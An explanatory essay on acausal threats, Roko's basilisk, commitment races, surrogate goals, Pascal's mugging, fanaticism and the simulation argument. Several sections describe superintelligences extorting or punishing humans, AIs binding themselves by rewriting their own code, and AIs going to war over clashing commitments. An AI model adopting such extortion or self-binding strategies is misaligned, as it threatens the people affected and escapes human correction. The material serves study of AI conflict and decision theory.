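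This obstacle exists under both causal and logical decision theory. Logical decision theorists also need the target's prediction to depend on the threatener's actual policy, just as they need such a link to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle would be much smaller between two superintelligences that could read each other's code, so acausal threats seem more plausible between them than against us.

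### Which AI should people obey?

To obey acausal threats, we would have to work out what the threateners want, because an AI in a universe we can't reach can't tell us its demands. For every such AI we imagine, we can imagine another that demands the opposite.

It is easier to guess what a future AI on Earth would want, because almost any AI with goals would prefer to have been built. But helping one AI to exist makes its rivals less likely to exist. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some AI will punish a woman for refusing to help it and a 0.9% chance that a rival will punish her for helping. Obeying then lowers her chance of punishment by only 0.1 percentage points.

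People who fear the basilisk reply that the simplest threat is the most likely, so the dangers don't cancel exactly. That is probably true, since exact cancellation would be a coincidence. But nobody has a good way to estimate either figure. If the second were 1.1% instead of 0.9%, obeying would make her less safe. Changing her decision theory wouldn't help, because all the theories require an estimate of what the AIs want. Whether she should act on a tiny difference when the possible harm is enormous is a separate question.

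### Refusing as a policy

Giving up causal decision theory can make it rational to refuse a threat as well as to carry one out. A causal decision theorist gives in to any threat that is credible enough, because refusing can't prevent a threat she has already received. A logical decision theorist treats her choice as also determining what a good predictor expected her to do, so her disposition to refuse may be why nobody threatens her.

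Suppose extorters demand $1,000 and always carry out their threat to impose a $10,000 loss on anyone who refuses. There is a 50% chance they will threaten Bob if he is the kind of person who pays, but only a 2% chance if he is the kind who refuses. Being a payer then costs him $500 on average, while being a refuser costs him $200. Because the punishment is ten times as bad as the demand, he should refuse as long as extorters threaten refusers less than a tenth as often as payers. If the punishment were a thousand times as bad, they would have to threaten refusers less than a thousandth as often.

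Refusal therefore works best against a threatener who predicts well. An extorter who predicts badly may threaten Bob by mistake and then feel obliged to go through with it, whereas a superintelligence that could foresee his refusal would have nothing to gain by threatening him. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky wrote that an obvious equilibrium is to accept every beneficial acausal trade and "ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail", although he acknowledged that nobody had proved this formally.

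Baumann suggests that some superintelligences might also choose not to make threats. An updateless agent that was equally likely to end up in Alice's position or Bob's would prefer, before knowing which, that nobody made threats, because a successful threat only moves $1,000 from one to the other, while a failed one destroys $10,500. The agent might stick to that policy even after finding itself with the button. But an AI that was always confident of being the one with the button would not have this reason for restraint.

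### Dividing $10

Refusing everything unfair causes problems when people disagree about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

A causal decision theorist accepts $1, since $1 is better than nothing. An evidential decision theorist does the same, because once she has seen the offer, her reply gives her no further evidence about its size. A proposer who knows this offers either one $1. An updateless player can instead adopt a policy of refusing anything below $9, and a causal decision theorist who foresees this will offer her $9. But if both players reason this way, each wants to hold firm and make the other give in. The Alignment Forum's *ultimatum game* entry reports that nobody has derived a solution from first principles.

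Yudkowsky suggests accepting unfair offers some of the time. As Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* explains, a player who accepts every low offer will receive low offers, but if players refuse anything below what they consider fair, two players who disagree by one cent about what is fair will both get nothing. Instead, when the proposer demands $6 of the $10, the other player accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so asking for more than half gains nothing. The table uses Arbital's formula, in which the probability of accepting is (5 / demand)^1.01.

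| Proposer demands | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

The refusals are deliberately mild, meant only to make unfair offers unprofitable, because, as *Probabilistic Negotiation* notes in retelling the rule, an unfair offer might be an honest mistake. The players still waste some money whenever they disagree. Stuart Armstrong had already proved that a bargaining method can't avoid all such waste without giving people a reason to lie about what they want.

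In experiments, people nearly always accept $5, and the lower the offer, the more often they refuse it. They are much more willing to accept $2 if they know the experimenter didn't let the proposer offer more, so they seem to be responding to the proposer's choice and not just the amount. Similarly, it would be silly to refuse the harvest from a poor field because it was unfairly small, since refusing won't make the field yield more next year.

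The same reasoning applies to Alice's button. If Bob pays with a probability just under one third, Alice loses slightly on average by threatening him, so she has no financial reason to do it. If she threatens him anyway, his average loss is about $7,000 instead of $10,000.

A target can safely give in only with a probability low enough that the threatener doesn't expect to gain from making the threat. The more influence the target has, the lower that probability must be. If an AI would gain 1,000 times as much from a person's help as it would lose by punishing her, she can give in at most about 0.1% of the time. For someone with great influence over the long-run future, Yudkowsky's rule is therefore almost the same as refusing outright. The rule also requires her to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. If she has no idea, as with a distant superintelligence, the only safe probability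 is zero.

### What if the threatener commits first?

Everything so far assumes that the threatener considers the target's policy before committing itself. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, asks what happens if it commits first. He describes agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options came about, as both "bullies" and "cowards". They are bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves.

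Such agents want to bind themselves as early as possible. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw theirs away at the same moment, they crash. In a commitment race, an agent loses if it learns about the other's commitment while it is still undecided, regardless of which commitment has the earlier date. A superintelligence that doesn't yet exist could therefore be "first" against someone who lives before it, if she works out what it will commit to before she has made up her own mind.

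But a person may have an advantage here. Baumann mentions an argument that the side that predicts worse does better, because the other side can see its commitments, while it can't see any commitment it would have to respond to. A superintelligence that reads people perfectly would see that a stubborn person will refuse, but she would be protected by not knowing what it had decided.

Two superintelligences would have no such protection from each other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but define bullying differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, they go to war.

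Suppose, for example, that two AIs have to divide 100 stars and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 100, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains and gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two thirds of the most it could use, or about 67 stars for the first and 33 for the second. If each AI adopts the solution that favours it, they demand 117 stars in total, and each thinks the other's demand is bullying.

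Yudkowsky's rule would reduce the damage. The second AI would accept the demand for 67 stars just under 75% of the time, because 50/67 is about 0.75, which still leaves about one chance in four of a war.

Kokotajlo thinks commitment races could be a more serious problem for AIs than for people. An AI can bind itself by changing its own code, which makes its threats easier to believe. It may also be harder to retaliate against and may not have to worry about its reputation. But he isn't certain the problem is big, and people do mostly avoid costly fights. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict too, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

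One remedy is to let agents withdraw a commitment when they discover that it clashes with someone else's. But an AI known to do this invites others to demand more, so it has a reason to stand firm.

### Does updatelessness solve the problem?

An updateless agent seems to have an answer to commitment races, because it can ignore a commitment that it hears about too late. If refusing was the best policy beforehand, the agent can still refuse after Alice has bound herself to press the button. But Alice may be updateless too, and may have bound herself because she expected most people to pay.

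An updateless agent has to choose its policy using the beliefs it had beforehand, which may be wrong. Suppose that in a game of chicken a crash costs each driver 100. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the one who swerves loses 1, and if both swerve they get nothing. Going straight is then the better policy for a driver who thinks the other is less than 4.8% likely to go straight. If both drivers start out believing that this chance is 3%, each expects to gain 1.85 on average by going straight, so both commit to it and lose 100 each.

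Either driver could try to find out more before committing, but a driver who would swerve on learning that the other had committed gives the other a reason to commit. An updateless agent may therefore want to settle its policy while it still knows very little, which is also when it's most likely to misjudge the other side.

Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents are afraid of knowledge. He argues that they can learn anything they like and then do whatever their earlier selves would have wanted them to do on learning it. His critics agree that updateless agents can learn, but argue that the earlier self still has to decide which discoveries should change the plan, using only its earlier beliefs. Two agents that started with different beliefs can each follow their own plan perfectly and still crash.

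*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an agent can resist acausal influence by committing itself before it simulates the other side. Within days its author found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the solution might stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

So updatelessness gives a person a good reason to refuse a threat that comes from a good predictor. But it doesn't guarantee that the other side has predicted her, or that two stubborn agents will avoid a fight. Adopting a permanent policy after a few minutes' thought is also risky. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and later wrote that he was glad he "couldn't actually commit to anything then".

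### When is a demand a threat?

An agent that refuses threats and accepts fair offers also needs a way to tell them apart. The usual test compares the proposal with what the agent would have got if the other side had ignored the agent. Baumann's similar baseline is what each side would do if it simply pursued its own interests.

Baumann also gives a case where this baseline produces an odd result. Some countries punish bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. A completely selfish person wouldn't help by default, and the law makes that person worse off than if everyone else had left them alone, so it technically counts as extortion. Yet most people consider such laws legitimate. He explains this by arguing that people condemn extortion because it makes most of them worse off, while these laws make most of them better off.

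An AI could use the same reasoning to defend Roko's punishments as a penalty for refusing to rescue the people whom a larger donation would have saved. We might reply that the punishment is wildly out of proportion, but then we are no longer using the baseline to decide what to refuse.

Rewards cause a different problem, because it can be unclear whether a promised reward is an offer or a threat. Suppose a superintelligence promises long and happy lives only to those who helped to create it. This is a threat to take something away if it would otherwise have given everybody such a life, and an offer if it would have given it to nobody. Nobody alive today can find out what the AI would have done in that situation, which never arises.

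Torturing people who refused to donate is a clearer case. An AI that ignored these people would be unlikely to torture them, so this is a threat on any plausible baseline. The uncertainty matters more for bargaining between superintelligences, where one might sincerely believe it was refusing a threat while the other believed it had made a reasonable request.

### Making failed threats harmless

Good reasoning may not prevent every conflict, so some researchers have looked for ways to make conflicts less destructive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed one such method in 2016 while working for the center, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AIs. Baumann published the idea in 2017 and named it a surrogate goal, and Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

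A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really cares about. Suppose Bob could make himself hate the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size as much as he hates losing $10,000. Alice could make the sphere for $499, $1 less than it costs her to press the button. If Bob is equally likely to give in to either threat, she prefers to threaten him with the sphere. The table measures Bob's losses by what he originally cared about and assumes that he gives in 40% of the time.

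| What Alice threatens to do | Her average gain | His average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy Bob's money | $100.00 | $6,400 |
| Make the sphere | $100.60 | $400 |

Alice and Bob both do better, although she still profits from extorting him. If Bob gave in less often to threats about the sphere, she would go back to threatening his money. So the plan requires Bob to dread the sphere as much as losing everything, or at least to act as if he did. A person can't simply decide to feel that way, but it might be possible to design an AI that does.

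Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) defines as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Another kind is a simulated conflict, in which two AIs that fail to agree simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting. These AIs don't have to agree on what is fair, which the two AIs dividing the stars couldn't do.

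In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but add a clause that applies only if both have adopted it. Under this clause, if talks fail, each may try to take over but neither will use a doomsday device. The outcome might still be terrible, but both prefer it to the device being set off.

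Agents may still refuse to take part. If failure becomes less harmful, a negotiator may be tempted to demand more, much as people with insurance may take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore considers requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. The agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, and would then have to bargain over that. Oesterheld has pointed out that even if a change would make everyone better off than their default strategies would, some agents might prefer a third option to both.

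Agents also have to trust that others will keep their word. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check only afterwards. They give efficient methods for some cases of deciding whether a safe improvement exists, and show that other cases are computationally hard.

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements without encouragement. He worries that early AIs, or the people in charge of them, will make crude commitments that rule them out. Surrogate goals, for example, may work only if an agent adopts them before it decides how much to demand. A well-meant rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask.

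### Norms among distant civilisations

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that discussions of acausal trade focus too much on deals between two parties, especially the worst ones. If many civilisations reason about one another, he thinks it makes more sense to ask what norms most of them would support. He calls this "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of the norms to be familiar, such as respecting others' boundaries and getting their consent.

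Stories about acausal trade usually have one civilisation simulating another, which is simulating the first, and so on without end. Critch points out that agents can reach the same agreements by writing arguments about each other, which takes far less computing. He uses Payor's lemma, a result in logic, to show that this reasoning need not be circular. Suppose the members of a group will all follow a norm if they can prove "if there is a proof that we all follow it, then we do". The lemma implies that they all follow it, and its proof takes only a few lines.

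A norm against extortion seems like one that agents could agree on, because failed threats destroy value and most agents can't be sure they will never be threatened themselves. But each agent would prefer to leave enforcement to others, and very powerful agents would need the norm's protection less. Superintelligences might even agree to leave one another alone without extending the agreement to humans, much as people respect each other's rights but don't consider the bacteria they kill when they wash their hands.

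Critch points out that people often break norms they accept, and he strongly suspects that AIs wouldn't discover and obey acausal norms by themselves, so he doesn't claim that the norms would protect us automatically. His argument makes it less plausible that most distant minds are extorters, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any particular AI, including the first superintelligence people build.

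### What can a person do now?

In 2010, Yudkowsky advised people not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He reasoned that a threatener can gain only from people whose predictions depend on what it would really do. Someone who tried to work out an imagined AI's exact policy so that she could obey it would be trying to remove the main obstacle to the threat. She would almost certainly fail, and she would gain nothing by succeeding. Yudkowsky also thought people should leave any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly superintelligence. He suggested that it could cancel out whatever people had done in response to acausal threats, so that nobody gained from making them.

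Studying extortion in general is different because researchers can work out how AIs should bargain without guessing what any particular AI might demand of them. Baumann recommends this study as a way to prepare for threats.

The advice also doesn't mean that somebody who has already read about the basilisk, or spent months worrying about it, is in danger. Worrying doesn't give her access to the AI's source code. Her picture of the AI would be the same whether or not it planned to punish anyone, so it would have no reason to carry out the threat. She only has to leave the threat out of her decisions, and doesn't need to prove she has the willpower to resist for ever.

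In practice, this means doing what she would have done if she had never heard of the threat. If she was already giving 10% of her income to reduce existential risk, she should go on giving 10%. Giving more would reward the threat, and giving less to spite an imagined AI would still mean changing her spending because of the threat.

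## Should tiny chances of enormous stakes move us?

Someone who accepts every objection to Roko's basilisk may still think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the objections are wrong, and that the possible suffering is vast enough to make even that chance important. People sometimes defend the hinge of history claim in the same way. They say that we may well have little influence over the long-run future, but that we should act as if we had a lot because so much is at stake. We need to know whether this reasoning works, and whether the hinge claim can be defended without it.

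### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. There aren't enough atoms in the known universe to write the number out, but a short computer program can define it.

Pascal's mugging is a problem for a standard way of setting prior probabilities, which favours simple hypotheses. Each extra bit of information needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior, so 20 extra bits reduce it about a millionfold. But a few more bits can describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the mugger can raise the stakes much faster than the probability falls.

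Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the story into a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. Pascal, who values his wallet at one happy day of life, turns down an offer of 2,000 times its contents because he doubts the mugger has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16), so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be a fair trade for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days on average, and Pascal hands the wallet over.

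Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the mugger might just as easily kill the people if someone paid him. The two dangers, like those from the basilisk and its rivals, are unlikely to cancel exactly. Yudkowsky replied that with stakes this large, any difference would outweigh everything else.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that the prior should fall as the number of people at stake rises. If the lives of *N* people depend on one person's decision, only about one person in *N* can be in that position, so before looking at any evidence we should put our chance of being that person at no more than about 1/*N*. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. The table compares it with a fixed credence of 10^-16 that the mugger will carry out his threat.

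| People threatened (*N*) | Expected deaths at a fixed credence | Most expected deaths under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 10^16 | 1 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10^100 | 10^84 | 1 |

With the penalty, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. But saving one life for five dollars would still be a bargain, so Yudkowsky combines this penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. If the mugger's story takes 40 bits to describe, the expected number of deaths falls to about one trillionth.

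Hanson's leverage penalty is closely related to MacAskill's prior against the hinge claim. Both treat us as if we were picked at random from a huge population. But the penalty depends on how many lives are at stake, while MacAskill's prior depends only on how we rank in influence, so it would be just as low if the most influential people had only slightly more influence than everyone else.

### When the sky opens

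In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky imagines someone who applies the penalty strictly. The mugger says he will save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)) if his target pays. When the target refuses, the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky and appears inside it at a control panel. The target still refuses, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would require stronger evidence than any human brain could take in.

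A few days later, a colleague shows the same man some simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. He works out that they would let our descendants create a googolplex of people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. He thinks this would give people alive today, including himself, far too much influence, so he concludes that the equations must be wrong despite the evidence for them.

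One reply is that he should at least respond to evidence. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability then rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, which means a billion lives saved on average for five dollars. He should pay, even though he is still almost certain the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd, because if he saw strong evidence for something he had thought practically impossible, he would suspect his prior had been wrong. But the mugger would have to produce the evidence, not just ask people to imagine it.

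Yudkowsky also argues that we can believe we are influential despite the penalty. Suppose the galaxies we can reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the 100 billion or so humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior chance of being one of those humans at about 10^-68. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain roughly a million bits a second. If only early humans have experiences like ours, looking around the room is enough to show that we are early humans. Being among the 10,000 people who do most to save the future is ten million times less likely still, but that adds only about 23 bits. Nearly all of the improbability comes from being early, as Shlegeris also pointed out.

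However, looking around the room doesn't show that early humans decide what happens to the galaxies. Suppose two theories fit everything else we know equally well, but 200 billion people will live in total according to the first and 200 trillion according to the second. If we reason as though we were picked at random from all of them, our chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1/2 on the first theory and 1/2,000 on the second. Finding that we are among the first 100 billion therefore favours the theory with the shorter future by a factor of 1,000. This looks like an example of what Yudkowsky worried about, that his rule might imply "anything crazy on anthropic problems" (problems about what we can learn from our own place among observers).

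Some philosophers would cancel the factor of 1,000 by giving a theory more weight the more people it contains. But that would also cancel the leverage penalty on the mugger, whose story contains more people than any ordinary theory. So we can't easily use the penalty to dismiss the mugger while accepting the hinge claim.

### Is the hinge claim a mugging?

One better reason for treating the two claims differently is the evidence. The mugger offers only his word, while anyone can examine the case for the hinge claim, which draws on nuclear weapons, economic growth and progress in AI. People disagree about how strong that case is, but they can look for more evidence and change their minds, as MacAskill did.

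The basilisk has less support than the mugger in one respect. A mugger's words are at least slight evidence that paying will help, but nobody has made the basilisk's threat, and imagining an AI gives us no such evidence. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that you can mug yourself just by imagining that 3^^^^3 lives (a number of the size Yudkowsky had in mind) depend on what you do next. Another commenter replied that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might save or destroy that many people, and that this gives us no reason to type it or to avoid it.

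The probabilities also differ greatly in size. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an EA Forum post, points out that we routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them, so a risk at least that likely shouldn't remind us of Pascal's mugging. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century is far above that level. Yudkowsky regrets that people now call any high-stakes appeal a Pascal's mugging, even when the probability isn't low. He also thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause the original problem, since he would assign a probability below one in 10^18 to a stranger's claim to have magic powers.

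But the chance that a given person will prevent a catastrophe can be far smaller than the chance that it will happen. Suppose 1,000 people working together can reduce the risk by one percentage point. Each person's share is one in 100,000, which is still an ordinary sort of chance. If the same reduction costs $10 billion, a $100 gift lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion. The whole effort can therefore look like a sensible precaution even though a single gift looks like a long shot.

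Some arguments for protecting the future rely on much smaller chances. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one part in 10^24 would do more good than saving 100,000 lives. Accepting that trade would mean giving up 100,000 lives for a reduction in risk that would almost certainly make no difference.

Finally, the mugger chooses the stakes to persuade his target. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's dialogue and has a friend warn Pascal about a gang that asks people for their probabilities and then promises just enough to make paying look worthwhile. Such a mugger bases his number on how sceptical his target is, so it isn't evidence of what he can do. The size of the future, by contrast, doesn't depend on how sceptical we are. An acausal threat is like the mugger's promise, since an AI that makes one would choose the punishment for its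 effect on us. This is a reason to refuse threats as a matter of policy, but not to ignore risks such as asteroids, where nobody sets the stakes to influence us.

Even honest estimates of long shots tend to be too high on average. Suppose the true chance is 10^-15, and an estimator is equally likely to get it right, overestimate it tenfold or underestimate it tenfold. The average estimate is then 3.7 × 10^-15, because the overestimate adds much more than the underestimate takes away. A donor who knows this should plan to discount such estimates.

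Planning ahead doesn't fully protect Pascal. Suppose his money is worth one happy day to him. Half of all muggers have a 10^-16 chance of being honest and the rest have a 10^-20 chance, but Pascal can only guess which kind he has met. The average chance is about 5 × 10^-17. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, a mugger who promises him a 50% profit on his own estimate will offer 1.5 × 10^16 happy days. At the average chance, that offer is worth only 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger has to offer 1.5 × 10^20 days, which are worth about 7,500, so he should accept. His best plan is therefore to pay only the muggers who seem less honest.

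We can therefore dismiss the mugger and accept the hinge claim, as long as the case for the hinge rests on chances we would take seriously if the stakes were ordinary. If our only argument is that the future might be vast and we might just possibly affect it, we are multiplying a tiny chance by enormous stakes, as the mugger does, even though nobody is trying to cheat us.

### Fanaticism

Nothing so far shows that the mugger's arithmetic is wrong. Philosophers usually call the view behind it fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines this as the claim that a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, is better than any modest good we could have for certain. In one of his examples, a donor can either spend $2,000 on bednets that will prevent one death from malaria or fund research that has perhaps a one in 10^100 chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives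 in the distant future. A fanatic funds the research. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

Other options are to treat very small probabilities as zero or to limit how good or bad anything can be. Suppose nothing can matter more than a trillion times as much as five dollars. If the chance that the mugger will carry out his threat is 10^-16, the threat is on average no worse than losing a twentieth of a cent. A gift that raised the chance of a good future by one in a billion could still be worth up to $5,000. If the limit were only a million times, the gift would be worth at most half a cent. A limit in the right range would therefore let us dismiss the mugger without dismissing the hinge claim, but we would need a reason for choosing it other than liking the result.

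Avoiding fanaticism also means turning down trades that look very attractive. Suppose we can save one life for certain, and someone repeatedly offers to multiply the number of lives by a million if we accept a 1% lower chance of success. Each trade seems worth making, but after 2,300 of them the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10 billion. To avoid this, we have to refuse one of the trades, although it is hardly different from the one before.

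If total value has a limit and the universe already contains enough happy people to be near it, saving a million more adds almost nothing. Whether we should take a gamble could then depend, oddly, on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, or in galaxies we will never see. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used this kind of dependence to argue for fanaticism.

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that the general principle behind their argument can't be right if only the number of happy lives matters. This principle, called separability, is that we can compare two options without considering places that neither affects. In lottery W, we toss a coin until it lands heads, and create 2 happy lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each outcome creates one fewer life, so W is better than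 either. By separability, getting W's result both here and in a distant galaxy must then be better than getting X's result here and Y's there.

But Russell uses an extra coin to link X and Y. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice W's number. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right odds, yet together they always create exactly twice W's number, so the pair that should be worse does equally well every time.

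A version of separability restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes avoids this contradiction and still supports fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone would accept the restricted version except for reasons that also support the general one. He finds a similar contradiction among the premises of Wilkinson's strongest argument. He thinks every consistent view is very strange, and he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false.

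Fanaticism concerns how to act on a given probability, not what the probability should be, so even a fanatic needn't pay the mugger. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?*, another EA Forum post, recommends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. Its author admits that this won't rule out every long shot and that evidence could change our minds. Someone who rejects fanaticism can still work to prevent a catastrophe that has a one-in-six chance of happening. The debate matters most to people whose whole case for acting depends on a tiny chance.

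### Does acausal influence make long shots safer?

Risk-averse people who accept evidential decision theory may face less of a gamble than it seems. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that when we choose a risky option, we learn that many similar agents elsewhere probably choose one too. With enough independent attempts, the average result comes very close to the expected value.

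Suppose we can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million. Someone who dislikes risk might save the one, since the gamble almost always fails. Now suppose 100 million agents match our choice and their gambles are independent. If they all play safe, they save 100 million lives in total. If they all gamble, about 100 will succeed, and together they will almost certainly save between 700 million and 1.3 billion. Even a cautious person should then prefer the gamble. Wilkinson concludes that evidential decision theory implies risk neutrality in moral decisions, at least on plausible assumptions about the universe. He adds that anyone who finds this deeply implausible can treat it as an argument against the theory.

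The argument is much weaker if the gambles succeed or fail together. Suppose we are funding a method for making AI safe that has a 1% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a disaster, so a single attempt still has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Across 100 million civilisations, there is a 99% chance that the method fails everywhere and a 1% chance that it succeeds about 10,000 times. The chance of at least one success has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred, which is a big improvement, but the method will still probably fail. If the only uncertainty were whether the method was sound, having more civilisations try it wouldn't improve the odds at all.

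Acausal threats may be close to that extreme. Whether a superintelligence would punish people who ignored it depends partly on which decision theory capable minds adopt, and the answer may be much the same everywhere. If so, the people who give in because of a tiny chance that the threat is real will either all be right or, far more probably, all be wrong. Wilkinson's argument also applies only to people who care about distant strangers as much as those nearby, because someone who is afraid only for herself faces the same odds however many others make the same choice.

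## If our time looks pivotal, is it more likely to be a simulation?

We can tell that we are early humans by looking around only if nobody else has experiences like ours. But later civilisations might run ancestor simulations, which are detailed computer simulations of an earlier stage of a civilisation, and the conscious inhabitants would see the same sort of surroundings. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, quotes Yudkowsky as accepting that if our experiences happen in 10^20 simulations for every time they happen in reality, our likely influence on the future is diluted, although it may still be large.

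Bostrom's simulation argument (2003) concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run ancestor simulations, those that could run many almost never do, or we almost certainly live in one. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second, so a few willing civilisations could produce enough simulations to greatly outnumber real histories. If one civilisation in a thousand survives and runs a million simulations of its past, there are 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, and people who can't tell which kind they live in should think theirs is very probably simulated. Bostrom doesn't claim that we live in a simulation. *Simulation Expectation* (Thomas, 2024) puts his credence that simulated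 people greatly outnumber real ones at roughly a third, and Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports that the philosopher David Chalmers gives about 25% to our living in a simulation.

### Why simulate a decisive century?

MacAskill applied the argument to the hinge of history in 2019, though he left it out of his published chapter. Historians study the industrial revolution far more than fourth-century Indonesia, and our descendants would probably be especially interested in whichever period decided the future. If they simulate that period more often than others, people who seem to live in it have more reason than most to suspect they are in a simulation.

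This matters to longtermists because protecting the future is worth much less inside a simulation. The simulation will probably end soon anyway, and prolonging it may add no lives overall if the simulators would otherwise use the computer to run another. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, similarly argues that the risk that someone will shut down our simulation weakens the case for longtermist projects, whether or not we can reduce that risk. Longtermists need to know whether our time is both pivotal and real, and evidence that it seems pivotal is less help in settling this than they might hope.

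MacAskill didn't rely heavily on the argument. He saw it as a special case of his objection that the hinge claim is fishy, and was more inclined to think the claim was just poorly supported.

How much a pivotal-looking time affects the chance that we are in a simulation depends on how often simulators also simulate ordinary times. The table uses a 40% chance that anyone runs ancestor simulations. Its first two columns give the number of simulations for each real century if someone does.

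| Simulations of an ordinary century | Simulations of the decisive century | Chance that someone in an ordinary century lives in a simulation | Chance that someone in the decisive century does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 39.6% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 39.6% | 39.996% |

In the bottom row, living at the hinge makes almost no difference. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates this by comparing Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Simulators might run a huge number of extra simulations of Trump, but if they also run plenty of the whole planet, the janitor should suspect he is simulated nearly as much as Trump should. The same doubt about whether anybody runs simulations limits both men's suspicion. Thomas adds that a dull life might be part of a simulation of the whole world, run for the sake of the interesting people in it. Our apparent influence is therefore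 strong evidence of a simulation only if simulators focus almost entirely on the hinge.

### Learning from other civilisations' hinges

The AI researcher Richard Ngo noticed that simulations might not make our position any less surprising. Suppose a trillion trillion people will live after a hinge with a population of 10 billion. Without simulations, only about one person in 100 trillion lives at the hinge. If our descendants use a millionth of their resources to simulate it, they can run 100 million copies, and nearly everybody who seems to live at the hinge is in one of them. But these people are still only one in a million of everyone who ever lives. To make them one in ten, the simulators would have to use about a tenth of their resources.

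It is hard to see why a civilisation would simulate people like us. A comment on the LessWrong post *are we so good to simulate* points out that running a brain takes about the same resources whether it lives in a simulation or deals with the real world, so a civilisation that wanted more minds could create ones that live in the real world.

Ngo tentatively suggested that civilisations simulate each other's hinges to find out whose values to cooperate with. Agents who practise evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) benefit from knowing what distant agents value. If a civilisation's values settle during its hinge, others might simulate that period many times to see which values result. Our simulators might then be an unrelated civilisation that wants to know what our descendants will value.

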